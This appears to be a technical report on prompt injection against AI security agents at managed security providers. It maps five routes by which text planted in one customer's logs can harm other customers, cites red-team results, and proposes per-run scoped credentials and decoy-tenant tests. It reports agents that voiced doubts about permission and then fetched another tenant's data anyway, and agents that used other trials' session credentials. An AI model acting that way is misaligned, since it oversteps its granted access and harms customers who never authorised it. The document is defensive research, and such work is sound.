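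The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. This was a laboratory test by Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks, and if there were only ten trials, the true rate could be as low as about 56%. The result is still striking, because the same model ran none of the planted commands in *LogJack*. The two tests used different tools and tasks, but the most likely explanation is that Tenet put more effort into the text of its attack. *LogJack* used a fixed set of handwritten attacks, while Tenet had a second AI agent write the attack and revise it after every refusal, using the refusals to work out what wording the target would accept.

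### How well newer models resist

These models may be out of date, and there is good evidence that current ones have largely learned to ignore planted instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes a benchmark that the testing company Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks that had worked well in public competitions. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen.

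The improvement isn't uniform. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of the others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content, which is how telemetry reaches an agent. A provider therefore can't infer much about its own agent from the claim that "current models" resist these attacks.

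A bigger difficulty is that a benchmark of known attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write better injections. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against four models, all using extended thinking. Probes, an extra safeguard, inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

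| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Opus 5 resisted almost every attack in the weaker test and almost none in the stronger one, although only the attacker had changed. Anthropic regards the stronger test as highly permissive because Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, whereas real attackers don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with every attempt. This objection is fair for most products but weaker for a managed security provider, because an attacker with a tenant can practise on the real agent, and failed attempts look much like the other hostile traffic in the logs.

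When a classifier judges that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, the system passed on about 64% of requests, and nearly nine in ten of those led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did. Telemetry is full of break-in attempts, so a security agent could trigger the same classifier often and run on the weaker model when the material is most hostile. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, since fewer than 10% of the tool-use cases in the Gray Swan benchmark fell back to the older model. Security companies may be able to avoid the problem, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next version in November, invites them to apply for Mythos, the same model without Fable's strong cybersecurity restrictions.

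Retries raise the risk further, though by less than they would if attempts were independent. In that case, an attack that succeeds with probability p per attempt would succeed at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. VentureBeat reports that when the older Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the formula, at least one success in 200 attempts would be practically certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%, presumably because no attack worked in some scenarios. With safeguards, the rate over 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts, so the setting made more difference than the number of tries.

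Even a strong model can fail in a way that matters for a shared service. Reco, a security vendor, planted a false internal note in a sales record and asked Claude Fable 5 to work on that record. The model had instructions never to follow directions found in records, but it looked up the deals of an unrelated company named in the note. Both companies were prospects in the same seller's database, so the lookup didn't cross a boundary between tenants.

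A provider gets the most useful figure by attacking its own agent in the test tenant. It should place false claims of authority, forged log structure and fake repair notes in the fields listed in its inventory, and make many attempts, revising the attack after each failure. It should also record which model answered each request, because a fallback or a routine upgrade can change the result even if no one at the provider has changed the agent.

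## Listing the routes from one customer's case to another customer

A model that obeys text planted in one customer's logs may harm only that customer. The damage can reach a second customer only if something connects the two. Five connections are worth looking for: the agent's credential, the text the model reads in a single call, stored memory, objects that apply to every customer, and the trust that other agents and analysts place in the agent's conclusions. A provider can have several of these at once.

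In a hypothetical example, a dental practice, a hospital and a law firm use the same provider. An attacker has taken over one of the dental practice's six computers but at first has no access to the hospital or the law firm.

The hospital and the law firm can suffer three kinds of harm. Harm to availability means that something they need stops working, for example because the agent isolates a server. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) points out that where security tools reach physical equipment, a wrong action can disconnect a sensor or stop a controller. Harm to confidentiality means that someone sees their data. Logs are sensitive because they routinely contain credentials, internal addresses and user data.

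Harm to detection means the provider misses a real attack. It is the hardest of these harms to notice because everything keeps working. In a triage system described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a "benign" verdict closes the alert if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7 out of 1, or 0.9 in a stricter configuration, so one confident wrong verdict is enough to close the alert on a real attack.

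### Route 1: one credential covers several customers

This route exists if the agent's credential works for more than one customer and the agent chooses which customer to act on. Suppose the attacker tries to log in to the dental practice's server with a username written like a note from the provider's staff, saying that the same intruder is on the hospital's records server and that it needs isolating at once. The agent investigates the failed login, treats the note as genuine and calls the isolation tool with the hospital's name in the tenant field. The credential covers the hospital, so the call succeeds and cuts the hospital's records server off from the network.

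With a search tool, the agent could instead breach confidentiality by copying the hospital's log entries into the dental practice's case notes. An attacker who controls the practice's account with the provider could read them there.

Baig and colleagues tested the search version with agents that worked for one hotel but held a credential covering three. Besides using the plausible pretexts, they hid an instruction in a guest note that the agent's own tool returned, much as a log search would return a planted username. Gemini 3.1 Pro fetched another hotel's data in 9 of 18 trials with the hidden instruction. The other models, which included Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, never did in 48 trials. GPT-5.4-mini ignored the guest note every time but complied in all 18 trials when the instruction appeared in the user's message and imitated a system directive. A model's resistance to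 one kind of injection therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

The same researchers express the reach of one successful injection as a formula:

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every t in E(p)

Here p is the account the agent uses, E(p) is that account's entitlement, and Rows(t) is the data of tenant t. The formula does not include the customer whose case the agent is working on, so an agent on a dental case can reach as much data as one on a hospital case. For a security agent, the union would include response actions as well as data.

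Giving an agent a narrow credential may not close the route if the agent can also reach a broader one. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined servers that connect models to tools and describes two patterns. In the more common one, the server obtains authorisation once and reuses the access without checking who is calling. An agent can also use a credential meant for another run. Baig and colleagues kept the session files for all their trials in one folder, and some agents called the tool server with a file from a neighbouring trial. The log then attributed those calls to the trial the file belonged to, and so to the wrong agent.

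A provider has this route if a run can use any credential that also works for a second customer, including one that a tool server has stored or another run has left behind.

### Route 2: several customers' alerts share a context window

A context window is the text a model uses to produce an answer. A provider might put alerts from twenty customers into one window to save money, because the model then processes its standing instructions once instead of twenty times. The provider might also do this to help the model detect one attacker targeting several customers. An analyst's long chat with an agent also puts several customers' data in one window if the analyst moves from customer to customer without starting a new chat.

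Planted text in the dental practice's alert could then claim that every alert in the batch comes from an authorised test. If the model acts on this claim, it marks the hospital's alert as harmless. It needs no credential for the hospital, because its task already includes judging that alert. The main harm is that a real attack on the hospital could go undetected, although details from the hospital's alert could also appear in the dental practice's summary.

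Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, measured this effect on ordinary questions. They grouped the questions in fives and put an instruction in one of them, such as to attach a link to every answer or alter every result. The attack succeeded on 63% to 97% of questions on average, depending on the model, and the rates were almost the same for groups of ten. Telling the model to treat each question separately cut the success rate to below 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had little effect on smaller models.

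These figures are probably too high for a current security agent. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the planted instruction was in a user's question, where a model would be more likely to follow it than in a log entry.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports a similar spread between two robots controlled by a single model call. Text planted in one robot's input affected the other robot in three of five trials in one phase of the experiment and in all five in another. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread, even though the robots still shared a planner and a memory. Separate calls did not protect a robot whose own input contained the planted text.

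Data from two customers can also end up in the same context window by accident. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that connect models to tools, lists reusing a context window across users' sessions as a common example of failed isolation. A provider that records its model inputs can check for this by searching for any input that contains identifiers from two customers.

### Route 3: customers share memory, past cases or stored verdicts

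On this route, the agent saves something during one customer's run, such as a memory entry, a closed case to look up as a precedent, or a verdict on a file, and reads it during another customer's run.

Suppose the attacker plants a false claim in the dental practice's logs that the provider has approved a remote-support program. The agent closes the case and saves a note that the program is authorised. Three weeks later the attacker tricks an employee of the law firm into installing the same program. An alert fires, the agent searches for similar cases, finds its own note and closes the alert. The law firm's telemetry contains no planted text, so an injection filter applied to it would find nothing.

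A note in one customer's case can reach another customer through search, because a search system normally returns the most relevant documents regardless of who owns them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, built a document store for three invented tenants and ran 300 searches in which one tenant looked for another's material. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the searches returned at least one document from the wrong tenant, and with the check, none did. A provider's case archive may be especially prone to returning the wrong customer's documents, because many customers run the same software and generate nearly identical alerts.

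A permission check works only if each entry is labeled with the right owner. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system in which the step that condensed conversations into facts dropped the owner's name. The software let everyone read facts without an owner, including one user's note about a meeting. The developers caught the defect before it exposed any outside user, and they fixed it with one line of code.

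The check also has to use the right boundary. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory gateway that divided each tenant's agents into groups. The gateway checked the tenant but not the group, so a low-trust agent could read another group's entry. The developers fixed the flaw the next day, 31 May 2026. A similar flaw would be serious for a provider that rents memory from a vendor, because the vendor may treat the whole provider as one tenant. Checking only the tenant would then not separate the hospital from the dental practice.

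*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text planted in a single tool result could affect an agent's later tasks through memory alone. The study ran 155 sequences of tasks on five memory systems, and all five were susceptible. Some systems stored the text word for word, while others rewrote it or kept only part of it, so a search for the original wording could miss it. Tailoring the text to the memory system raised the attack's success rate by roughly 2% to 31%. Each sequence had its own memory, so the experiment shows that planted text can last, but it did not test whether the text can cross between customers.

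This route can still work even when injection rates within a single run are low. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that leading agents that resisted attacks designed to work immediately remained vulnerable to planted content that took effect during a later, unrelated request. Of the kinds of stored material it compared, reusable skills were the most vulnerable. The nearest equivalent at a security provider is a playbook that an agent writes or edits.

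In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), one user's queries planted records in an agent's memory that later misled it when it served other users. The attack reportedly stored its records more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that these results come largely from idealised conditions, so they are better evidence that the attack is possible than of how often it would work.

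**Damage without an attacker.** In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave shared agents honest information that was right for one user and wrong for others. In one case, a user explained that "last year" meant the past twelve months, and the agent later applied that meaning for someone who wanted the calendar year. Information carried over in this way changed 57% to 71% of the results, but the study used pairs of tasks chosen to make a mix-up likely. A security provider's agent could make a similar mistake if it learned that the dental practice uses the remote-support program and then treated the program as safe at the law firm, where it is a sign of a break-in.

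Shared memory can also give an agent another customer's credentials, which would reopen Route 1. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 logins from 99 simulated users. When an agent needed to sign in to an application, the memory search returned someone else's login for that application 84.7% of the time. With ordinary notes, the agents used that login in at most 3 of 60 runs. But when the right login was missing and the memory presented another user's login as the current user's, seven models used it in 80% to 94% of runs.

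Naming the owner in the note cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Most of the misuse returned when the note gave the wrong name, so the name has to come from the provider's records and never from text an attacker could have written.

A provider can check for this route with two test tenants. It places a unique, harmless phrase in the first tenant's telemetry, lets the agent finish the case, and waits for any overnight job that summarises or merges memories to run. It then opens a similar case for the second tenant and searches what the agent retrieves for the phrase or a paraphrase. Passing this test does not rule out every leak. In *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each user had a separate memory, but a malicious tool given unlimited opportunities still extracted 80% of the stored records.

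### Route 4: the agent writes an object that applies to everyone

This route needs an agent whose output can change a shared object, either directly or through software that accepts its recommendations. In a simple hijack, an attacker plants text in the dental practice's log instructing the agent to update the shared blocklist with an address the hospital uses to exchange scans. The agent never names the hospital and needs no credential for it.

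A blocklist entry mostly harms availability, while a change to a detection rule can harm detection, for example by making every customer's sensors ignore the attacker's program. The customers would see no disruption, and the attacker could then use the program against any of them.

**A deceived agent can do the same damage as a hijacked one.** A deceived agent still follows the provider's instructions, but it acts on false or misleading evidence. In the example, the attacker controls a machine at the dental practice and could make malware on it download its files from a popular document-sharing service. The log would record a real connection and contain no instructions. The agent sees malware fetching files from that address, wrongly concludes that the address belongs to the attacker, and blocks it for every customer. The law firm then can't open its clients' documents, and the hospital can't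 receive files from other clinics.

Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't help against this attack, and neither does an injection filter, because the attack contains no injection. Better judgement about evidence would help, such as checking how many customers use an address before blocking it. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but an agent makes it faster and may repeat it each time the attacker supplies the evidence.

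The closest experiment is in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), which studied agents that repair computer systems. The researchers sent an application crafted requests that made it produce misleading telemetry, and the agents responded with harmful repairs. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier on Security, 2025) gives the example of replacing a software package with an older, vulnerable version. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and three injection detectors missed it.

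These attacks fall between hijacking and deception, since the attacker wrote text and disguised it as evidence. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that cleaning the telemetry with a method that accounts for its structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. However, cleaning text probably wouldn't help when the misleading event really happened, as with the download at the dental practice.

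An attacker could also distort statistics that an agent relies on. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked for earlier users. An attacker reports false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one to all users. The paper suggests checking whether a single tenant supplies most of the evidence, such as 90% of the reported failures.

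The same check applies to blocklists. An auditor should ask which shared objects an agent's output can change without a person's approval, how many customers each object affects, and whether evidence from a single customer is enough to change it. In the example, evidence from the dental practice alone was enough to cut off the hospital.

### Route 5: another agent or an analyst trusts the summary

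Even if a provider gives each customer's agent its own credential and memory, a person or program above the agents may still act for all customers. Suppose planted text leads the agent on the dental case to report falsely that the intruder came in through a backup program's account and that disabling the account solved the problem. A coordinating agent reads the report, sees that the hospital has the same backup program, and tells the hospital's agent to disable the account there too, which stops the hospital's backups. At a provider without a coordinating agent, an analyst could repeat the fix by hand.

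Repeating a fix is often good practice, but here the coordinator or analyst relies on the summary without checking the events behind it, and summaries were the easiest output to corrupt in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of failure to systems that treat messages between agents as trusted reasoning by default. Agents can forward, summarise and store a message, and each step takes it further from its source.

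*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a simulation in which an attack spread through chats between random pairs of agents, in a population of up to a million. The agents ran an older model and were not doing security work, so the simulation is weak evidence of how fast an attack would spread at a provider. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites evidence that attacks spread more readily when agents share a memory than when each has its own, so this route is likely to be worse at a provider that also has Route 3.

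An approval step may not help much if the analyst reads only the summary of an action before approving it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens on which a phrase such as "Update customer record" hides a direct change to a live database, and reviewers who receive so many requests that they approve them without reading. The paper's list of threats was drawn up with the help of an AI model and reviewed by an expert. It is useful for identifying ways approval can fail, but it does not establish how often that happens.

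The harm depends on which action the coordinator or analyst repeats, so it could be of any kind. A reviewer can check for this route by picking a fix that the provider recently applied to several customers and finding out what the person or agent who extended it to the others had seen. If they had seen only the first customer's summary, and no events from the other customers, the route exists at that provider.

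### Which steps in the example researchers have demonstrated

No published test appears to run any of these routes from start to finish on a security provider's platform. The table gives the closest evidence for each step of Routes 1, 3 and 4 as they occur in the example, using the deceived agent for Route 4.

| Step in the example | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routes 1 and 3: text in the dental practice's log changes what the agent does | Demonstrated in laboratories | *LogJack* and Tenet's Ghostjacking |
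| Route 1: the agent requests the hospital's data and the server supplies it | Demonstrated with hotel data | Baig and colleagues |
| Route 1: the agent isolates the hospital's server | Inferred | The server would apply the same check to an action |
| Route 3: the agent saves planted text and acts on it in a later run | Demonstrated within one memory | *MemoryDojo* |
| Route 3: one party's stored text misleads the agent when it serves another | Demonstrated between users of a shared agent | *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* |
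| Route 3: the agent closes the law firm's alert because of the note | Inferred | None found |
| Route 4: misleading telemetry persuades an agent to take a harmful action | Demonstrated with system-repair agents | Pasquini and colleagues |
| Route 4: the agent adds a popular service to the shared blocklist | Inferred | None found |
| Route 4: the entry takes effect at every customer | Normal product behaviour | eSentire's global blocklist |

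Isolating the hospital's server is the safest assumption among the inferred steps, although a provider could still prevent it by requiring approval to use the isolation tool.

It is less certain that the agent would close the law firm's alert, because it would have to give an old note more weight than fresh signs of an intrusion. How often it would do so probably depends on how clear those signs are. An attacker could make this more likely by choosing a program that many businesses use legitimately.

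The blocklist step depends most on the individual provider. Many blocking systems keep a list of well-known addresses that they never block, which would protect the document-sharing service. The list might not protect a smaller service that matters only to hospitals, such as the one that carries their scans.

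## Confining each agent run to one customer

A provider can stop damage from spreading between customers through credentials, shared context and shared memory by giving each run access to only one customer. If the model then obeys planted text, it can harm the customer whose case it is working on, but it has no direct means of reaching another. Checking the tenant named in each request, the usual way to keep customers apart, does not confine a run to one customer.

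### Why a correct check lets the wrong request through

Baig and colleagues point out that this check assumes the caller's code determines which tenant the caller names, an assumption developers rarely state. If so, an attacker would have to change the code or steal the credential to change the name. The assumption fails for a language model because the model writes the name itself, and anything in its context window can influence what it writes, including text from attackers.

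Their reach formula, Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t) for every t in E(p), follows from this. If program code fixed the customer name, an agent working on the dental practice's case would reach only Rows(dental practice). When planted text can supply any name, the agent can reach every customer in the entitlement E(p).

The server never receives the identity of the customer whose case the agent is working on, so a more careful version of the same check wouldn't help. The provider has to shrink E(p) itself to one customer for each run, so that the union has a single term. Baig and colleagues' production system only confines each user to the hotels that the user's credential covers, which may be a whole portfolio.

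### The hotel experiment

The trials in which agents held a credential for three hotels were part of a larger experiment by Baig and colleagues, who compared the usual check with two alternatives in 373 trials across eight model configurations. They counted a leak when the server's log, rather than the agent's own report, showed that a tool result contained another hotel's data.

They compared three arms. In arm A, the tool had a field for the hotel's identifier, and the server correctly checked whether the account was entitled to that hotel's data. In arm B, the tool had no such field, and the server took the identifier from the session. Arm C was arm A plus a standing instruction to the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data, regardless of any instructions in other text.

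In the most revealing request, a user asked for the same figures from another hotel on the plausible pretext of comparing properties. The table shows how often the tool returned that hotel's data.

| Model | Arm A: hotel field | Arm B: no hotel field | Arm C: hotel field and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0 of 13 | Not tested |
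| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 0 of 13 | Not tested |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| Three GPT-5.6 versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

In arm A, every request an agent made for the other hotel's data succeeded, resulting in 26 leaks. Several agents questioned whether they had permission but fetched the figures anyway. The GPT-5.6 models never requested the other hotel's data, so the overall leak rate of 63% depends heavily on the mix of models.

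In arm B, the server accepted no call for another hotel. In 12 of the 56 trials, the agent still obtained the data by bypassing the tool, because the test did not protect the agent's scope cryptographically.

Claude leaked in all 18 trials without the instruction in arm C and in none of 18 with it. But zero leaks in 18 trials is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 18%, and the instruction is only text in the same context window as the attacker's. The researchers did not test the instruction on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, both of which had followed injected instructions in arm A.

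The injected instructions caused leaks in 46 of 132 trials in arm A and in none of 108 in arms B and C. The absence of leaks in arms B and C is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which also resisted the same injections in arm A. The main reason to remove the field is how the interface works, since without that field a model has nowhere to name a hotel.

All the data came from one hotel-management system to which the agents had read-only access, and three of the four authors work for the company that runs the system. Each of the two small open models had only four trials in total. The leak rates may not carry over to security providers, but the finding that an entitlement check accepts any covered tenant should, because it follows from the design of the check.

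### Opening a run for one case

The provider's ordinary software, not the model, should decide which customer a run is for. It can identify the customer from the connection that delivered the alert, provided each sensor or log collector has its own key. It shouldn't rely on a company name, domain or computer name inside the alert, because an attacker may have written that text. If a case seems to involve two customers, the software should open a separate run for each.

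The software then requests a credential that names the customer, the case, the tools the run may call and the expiry time. The issuing service signs the credential with a private key, and the tool server can verify the signature with the matching public key. Changing any character of the credential makes verification fail, and nobody can produce a valid replacement without the private key. The credential resembles Hardy's capability because it both identifies a customer and carries permission to act there.

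The tool server should verify the signature on every call and identify the customer only from the credential. Baig and colleagues sent their live server seven kinds of request without a valid credential, including some with expired, unsigned or altered credentials, and it rejected them all.

Small errors in how software reads a credential can undo this protection. During development, the same team found that its software accepted digits from other writing systems, so group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same tenant. The corrected software accepts only the digits 0 to 9.

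The credential can expire quickly because automated runs are short. Sophos reports an automated response 89 seconds after case creation, so a 15-minute credential would be ample for a case like that. If a case must wait for an analyst, the software can issue a new credential after confirming that the case is still open and the organisation is still a customer. The agent should also have no shell, no access to files and no network connections beyond its tools, because it could use any of these to find a broader credential.

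### Tools that cannot name another customer

If a run on the dental practice's case has a credential for that customer only, a correct check already refuses its requests involving the hospital. Removing the tenant field from every tool protects the provider if that check has a mistake. Baig and colleagues note that when each tool applies its own filter, developers have more places to forget it as the number of tools and database tables grows, and a forgotten filter produces no error. They recommend applying the filter in a layer below the tools.

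A query that bypasses that layer fails with an error if the database enforces the filter, but can return every customer's data if the application's code enforces it. During the study, the hotel system enforced the filter in the application's code, because enforcing it in the database required changes to the production database. The researchers had tried database enforcement only on a local copy.

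Other inputs can identify a customer indirectly. A machine identifier may refer to one of the hospital's machines, so the server has to confirm that the machine belongs to the run's customer before isolating it. Free-form searches are harder to restrict, because the text of a query can name another customer's data. In Sentinel, Microsoft's service for collecting and searching security logs, each log store is called a workspace, and one of Microsoft's example queries combines two tenants' records by naming a second workspace. The safest protection is a credential with no rights to that second workspace, because a filter on the query's text would have to anticipate every way of writing the name.

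Filters can easily miss linked records. The hotels shared a guest registry, and 15.72% of the rows in one relationship linked one hotel's record to another's. A tool that filtered only the first record would expose one hotel's guest names and telephone numbers to another. A security provider could have the same problem with a shared record of a malicious address that lists every customer where the address appeared.

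Two current products take opposite approaches to choosing the customer. CrowdStrike's *Flight Control (MSSP)* describes a server that connects AI agents to the company's security platform. The operator names one customer when starting the server, and every tool acts only on that customer until the server stops. Serving another customer requires a separate copy of the server.

The model therefore cannot switch customers within a copy, but the set-up has gaps. The server's configuration contains the credentials of the provider's parent account, so an agent that could read it might gain access well beyond one customer. The server also defaults to the parent account if the operator forgets to name a customer. An agent connected to several copies can again choose between customers.

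Microsoft's tools for exploring Sentinel data, which are partly in preview, let the model choose which workspace to query. One tool lists every workspace available to the account, and the query tool has an optional field for a workspace's identifier. Microsoft supports access by software identities as well as people. A provider that connected an agent through an account covering many customers' workspaces would recreate arm A of the hotel experiment.

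### Separate context and memory

Each run should start with an empty context window, to which the provider adds its standing instructions and the material for one case. The same applies to chats between analysts and agents. When an analyst moves from the dental practice to the hospital, the software should automatically open a new chat.

Reused software can also carry one customer's access into another customer's run. Programs often keep database connections open for the next request. If a connection still had the dental practice's scope, the hospital's run would get the dental practice's data even though its query was correct, and the log would not show the error. Baig and colleagues avoid this by opening a new connection for every request. Opening one took a median of 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, although the researchers' VPN caused some of the delay.

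At that rate, connections would add about 32 seconds to an investigation with 50 queries, which is a lot for a service that aims to respond within 89 seconds. But a run that serves only one customer can keep one connection open until it ends, so the delay occurs only once. Queries may also be faster. With the filter in the database, a query covering one hotel took 186 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds for twenty hotels.

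Arceo and Narsing recommend protecting memory and past cases by recording each document's owner when the document enters the store and checking permission before any text reaches the model. They assume the model may leak anything in its context, so a check on its answer would come too late. They treat saved conversations the same way, with a permission check at every turn.

The order of searching and filtering also matters. Suppose the software finds the ten most similar cases in the whole archive and then removes those that don't belong to the law firm. Nothing leaks, but if all ten belong to other customers, the agent gets no precedents even when the law firm has some. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend databases that apply the ownership filter during the search.

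Customers can still share a model, which is much cheaper than running a separate one for each. But the design controls only what enters the model's context, not what the model learned in training, so a provider that trains models on customers' cases needs separate safeguards for that data.

Some lessons should reach every customer, such as the fact that a new software update causes false alarms. A run can propose such a lesson as a shared change for approval, but it shouldn't write the lesson into shared memory itself.

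### Testing with a decoy tenant

A decoy tenant is an invented customer with realistic machines, accounts and logs, and a unique code in each record. An agent working on another customer's case has no legitimate reason to access the decoy, so if it does, confinement has failed.

The tester opens a run for a second invented customer and plants instructions in that customer's telemetry for the agent to search the decoy's logs, isolate one of its machines and recall its past cases. The test should also include a plausible request from an analyst, since such requests worked so well on the hotel agents. The tester then checks the server's log and the state of the decoy's machines, and searches everything the model received for the codes.

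A clean result might mean only that the model did not act on the requests. The tester should therefore also send calls directly to the tool server, without the model, using the run's credential. These calls should include the decoy's machine identifiers and queries that name its log store. The tester should repeat some of them with expired and altered credentials.

The test also needs a run for the decoy itself, which should find the codes. Without that run, a server that returns nothing to anyone would pass. Baig and colleagues included a similar control, confirming that a different entitlement returned the rows for its own hotel.

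### What Microsoft's delegation methods let an agent reach

Providers often work on customers' Microsoft systems, and Microsoft offers three ways to give them access. With granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP), the customer approves a list of roles, and the provider chooses which of its accounts get them by adding those accounts to a security group. Azure Lighthouse lets accounts in the provider's tenant work on customers' resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. With guest accounts, which Microsoft calls B2B collaboration, the customer admits individual provider accounts into its own tenant.

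Microsoft compares the three in its documentation for Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff. The table combines that comparison with information from other Microsoft pages. Defender is Microsoft's product for protecting machines, accounts and email.

| | GDAP | Azure Lighthouse | Guest accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reaches | Defender and device management; Sentinel in preview | Sentinel and other Azure resources, but not Defender | Whatever the customer's roles allow, including Defender and Sentinel |
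| Where the work happens | Inside each customer's tenant | In the provider's tenant | Inside each customer's tenant |
| Who selects the accounts | The provider | The provider, under a template the customer deploys | The customer |
| Time limit | Two years at most | Optional | Optional; 365 days in Microsoft's example |

Lighthouse makes it easiest to work across customers. An analyst can use Security Copilot from the provider's tenant on any customer's Sentinel workspace that the analyst's account can access. *Azure Lighthouse support for MSSP use of Security Copilot Sentinel scenarios* (vbeizer, 2025) also described a plan to run one prompt on several customers' workspaces in parallel. A hijacked agent with such an account could search the logs of every customer the account can access, and the account's roles would determine whether it could change anything.

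GDAP and guest accounts work inside each customer's tenant, but they don't confine an agent whose account has access to every tenant. Microsoft also has a portal where one account can manage up to 100 tenants through either method.

With GDAP, the provider could use a single security group for all its customers, but any agent whose account was added to that group would have access to every customer. Microsoft's documentation page *Cross-tenant delegated administration* (2026, revised 27 July) advises against this and recommends that each customer's group contain only the technicians who help that customer.

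Guest accounts give the customer more control. Microsoft's *Provide managed security service provider (MSSP) access* gives an example in which the customer creates the groups and approves each request. Only the higher of the two analyst tiers can use live response, which opens a command line on a customer's machine, so a customer could keep an agent's account in the lower tier. But the customer controls only its own tenant and can't stop the provider from using the same account elsewhere.

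Whichever method it uses, the provider should create a separate identity for each customer and delegate only that customer's resources to it. The software that starts a run can then request a short-lived token for only that identity. Lighthouse accepts software identities in its templates. Microsoft's pages on GDAP and guest accounts mostly describe human staff, so a provider using either method should confirm that its agent can sign in that way.

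The time limits in the table don't replace a short-lived credential, because a delegation that lasts a year covers every run in that year. Microsoft's system for activating roles temporarily always requires a person with a web browser, according to secopslab's *Notes on multi-tenant Defender and Sentinel management*, so an agent working unattended at night couldn't use it.

Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether GDAP covers Sentinel. In *How Granular Delegated Admin Privileges (GDAP) allows Sentinel customers to delegate access*, Basha (2026) announced a public preview from 16 April that extends GDAP to Sentinel and to providers that are not Microsoft resellers. After the customer and the provider agree on the relationship, the customer's Sentinel permissions must be assigned separately. But Microsoft's pages on Security Copilot and the multitenant portal still list Sentinel as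 unsupported under GDAP. Those pages may be out of date, or the preview may not extend to those products. A provider should try GDAP with Sentinel in a test tenant before designing a service around it.

Providers seem to have favoured guest accounts. In notes that appear to predate the preview, secopslab reports that none of the writer's provider clients used GDAP for security operations. Guest accounts had become their main method for daily work, though queries across workspaces still seemed to need Lighthouse. Microsoft is now moving Defender to a new role system, which leaves guest and GDAP access unchanged, according to *Tenant will be auto-enabled into Microsoft Defender Unified RBAC*.

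### What separate runs cannot see

The main drawback of confinement is that no run can compare customers. Suppose an attacker uses one address to try two passwords at each of 200 customers. Each agent finds two failed logins, which is unremarkable, and closes the case. Someone looking across all the customers would see 400 attempts from the same address. Huntress could recognise the fixed order of the ConnectWise sign-ins because it monitors many customers.

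Customers pay partly for this wider view. *Azure Day 2026* (2026), a marketing page from the provider eGroup, lists "cross-customer threat intelligence" among the reasons to buy a managed service instead of building a security team. Confinement therefore removes something the provider may have promised, unless the provider supplies it another way.

### A read-only comparison service

A provider can move the comparison out of the agents' runs and into a service that handles a fixed set of queries. For example, the agent on the law firm's case might submit the hash of a remote-support program (a short code computed from the file's contents). The service might report that 31 customers have the program, that the provider first saw it 14 months ago and that it appeared in two confirmed attacks. The agent would not receive the other customers' names or any text from their logs.

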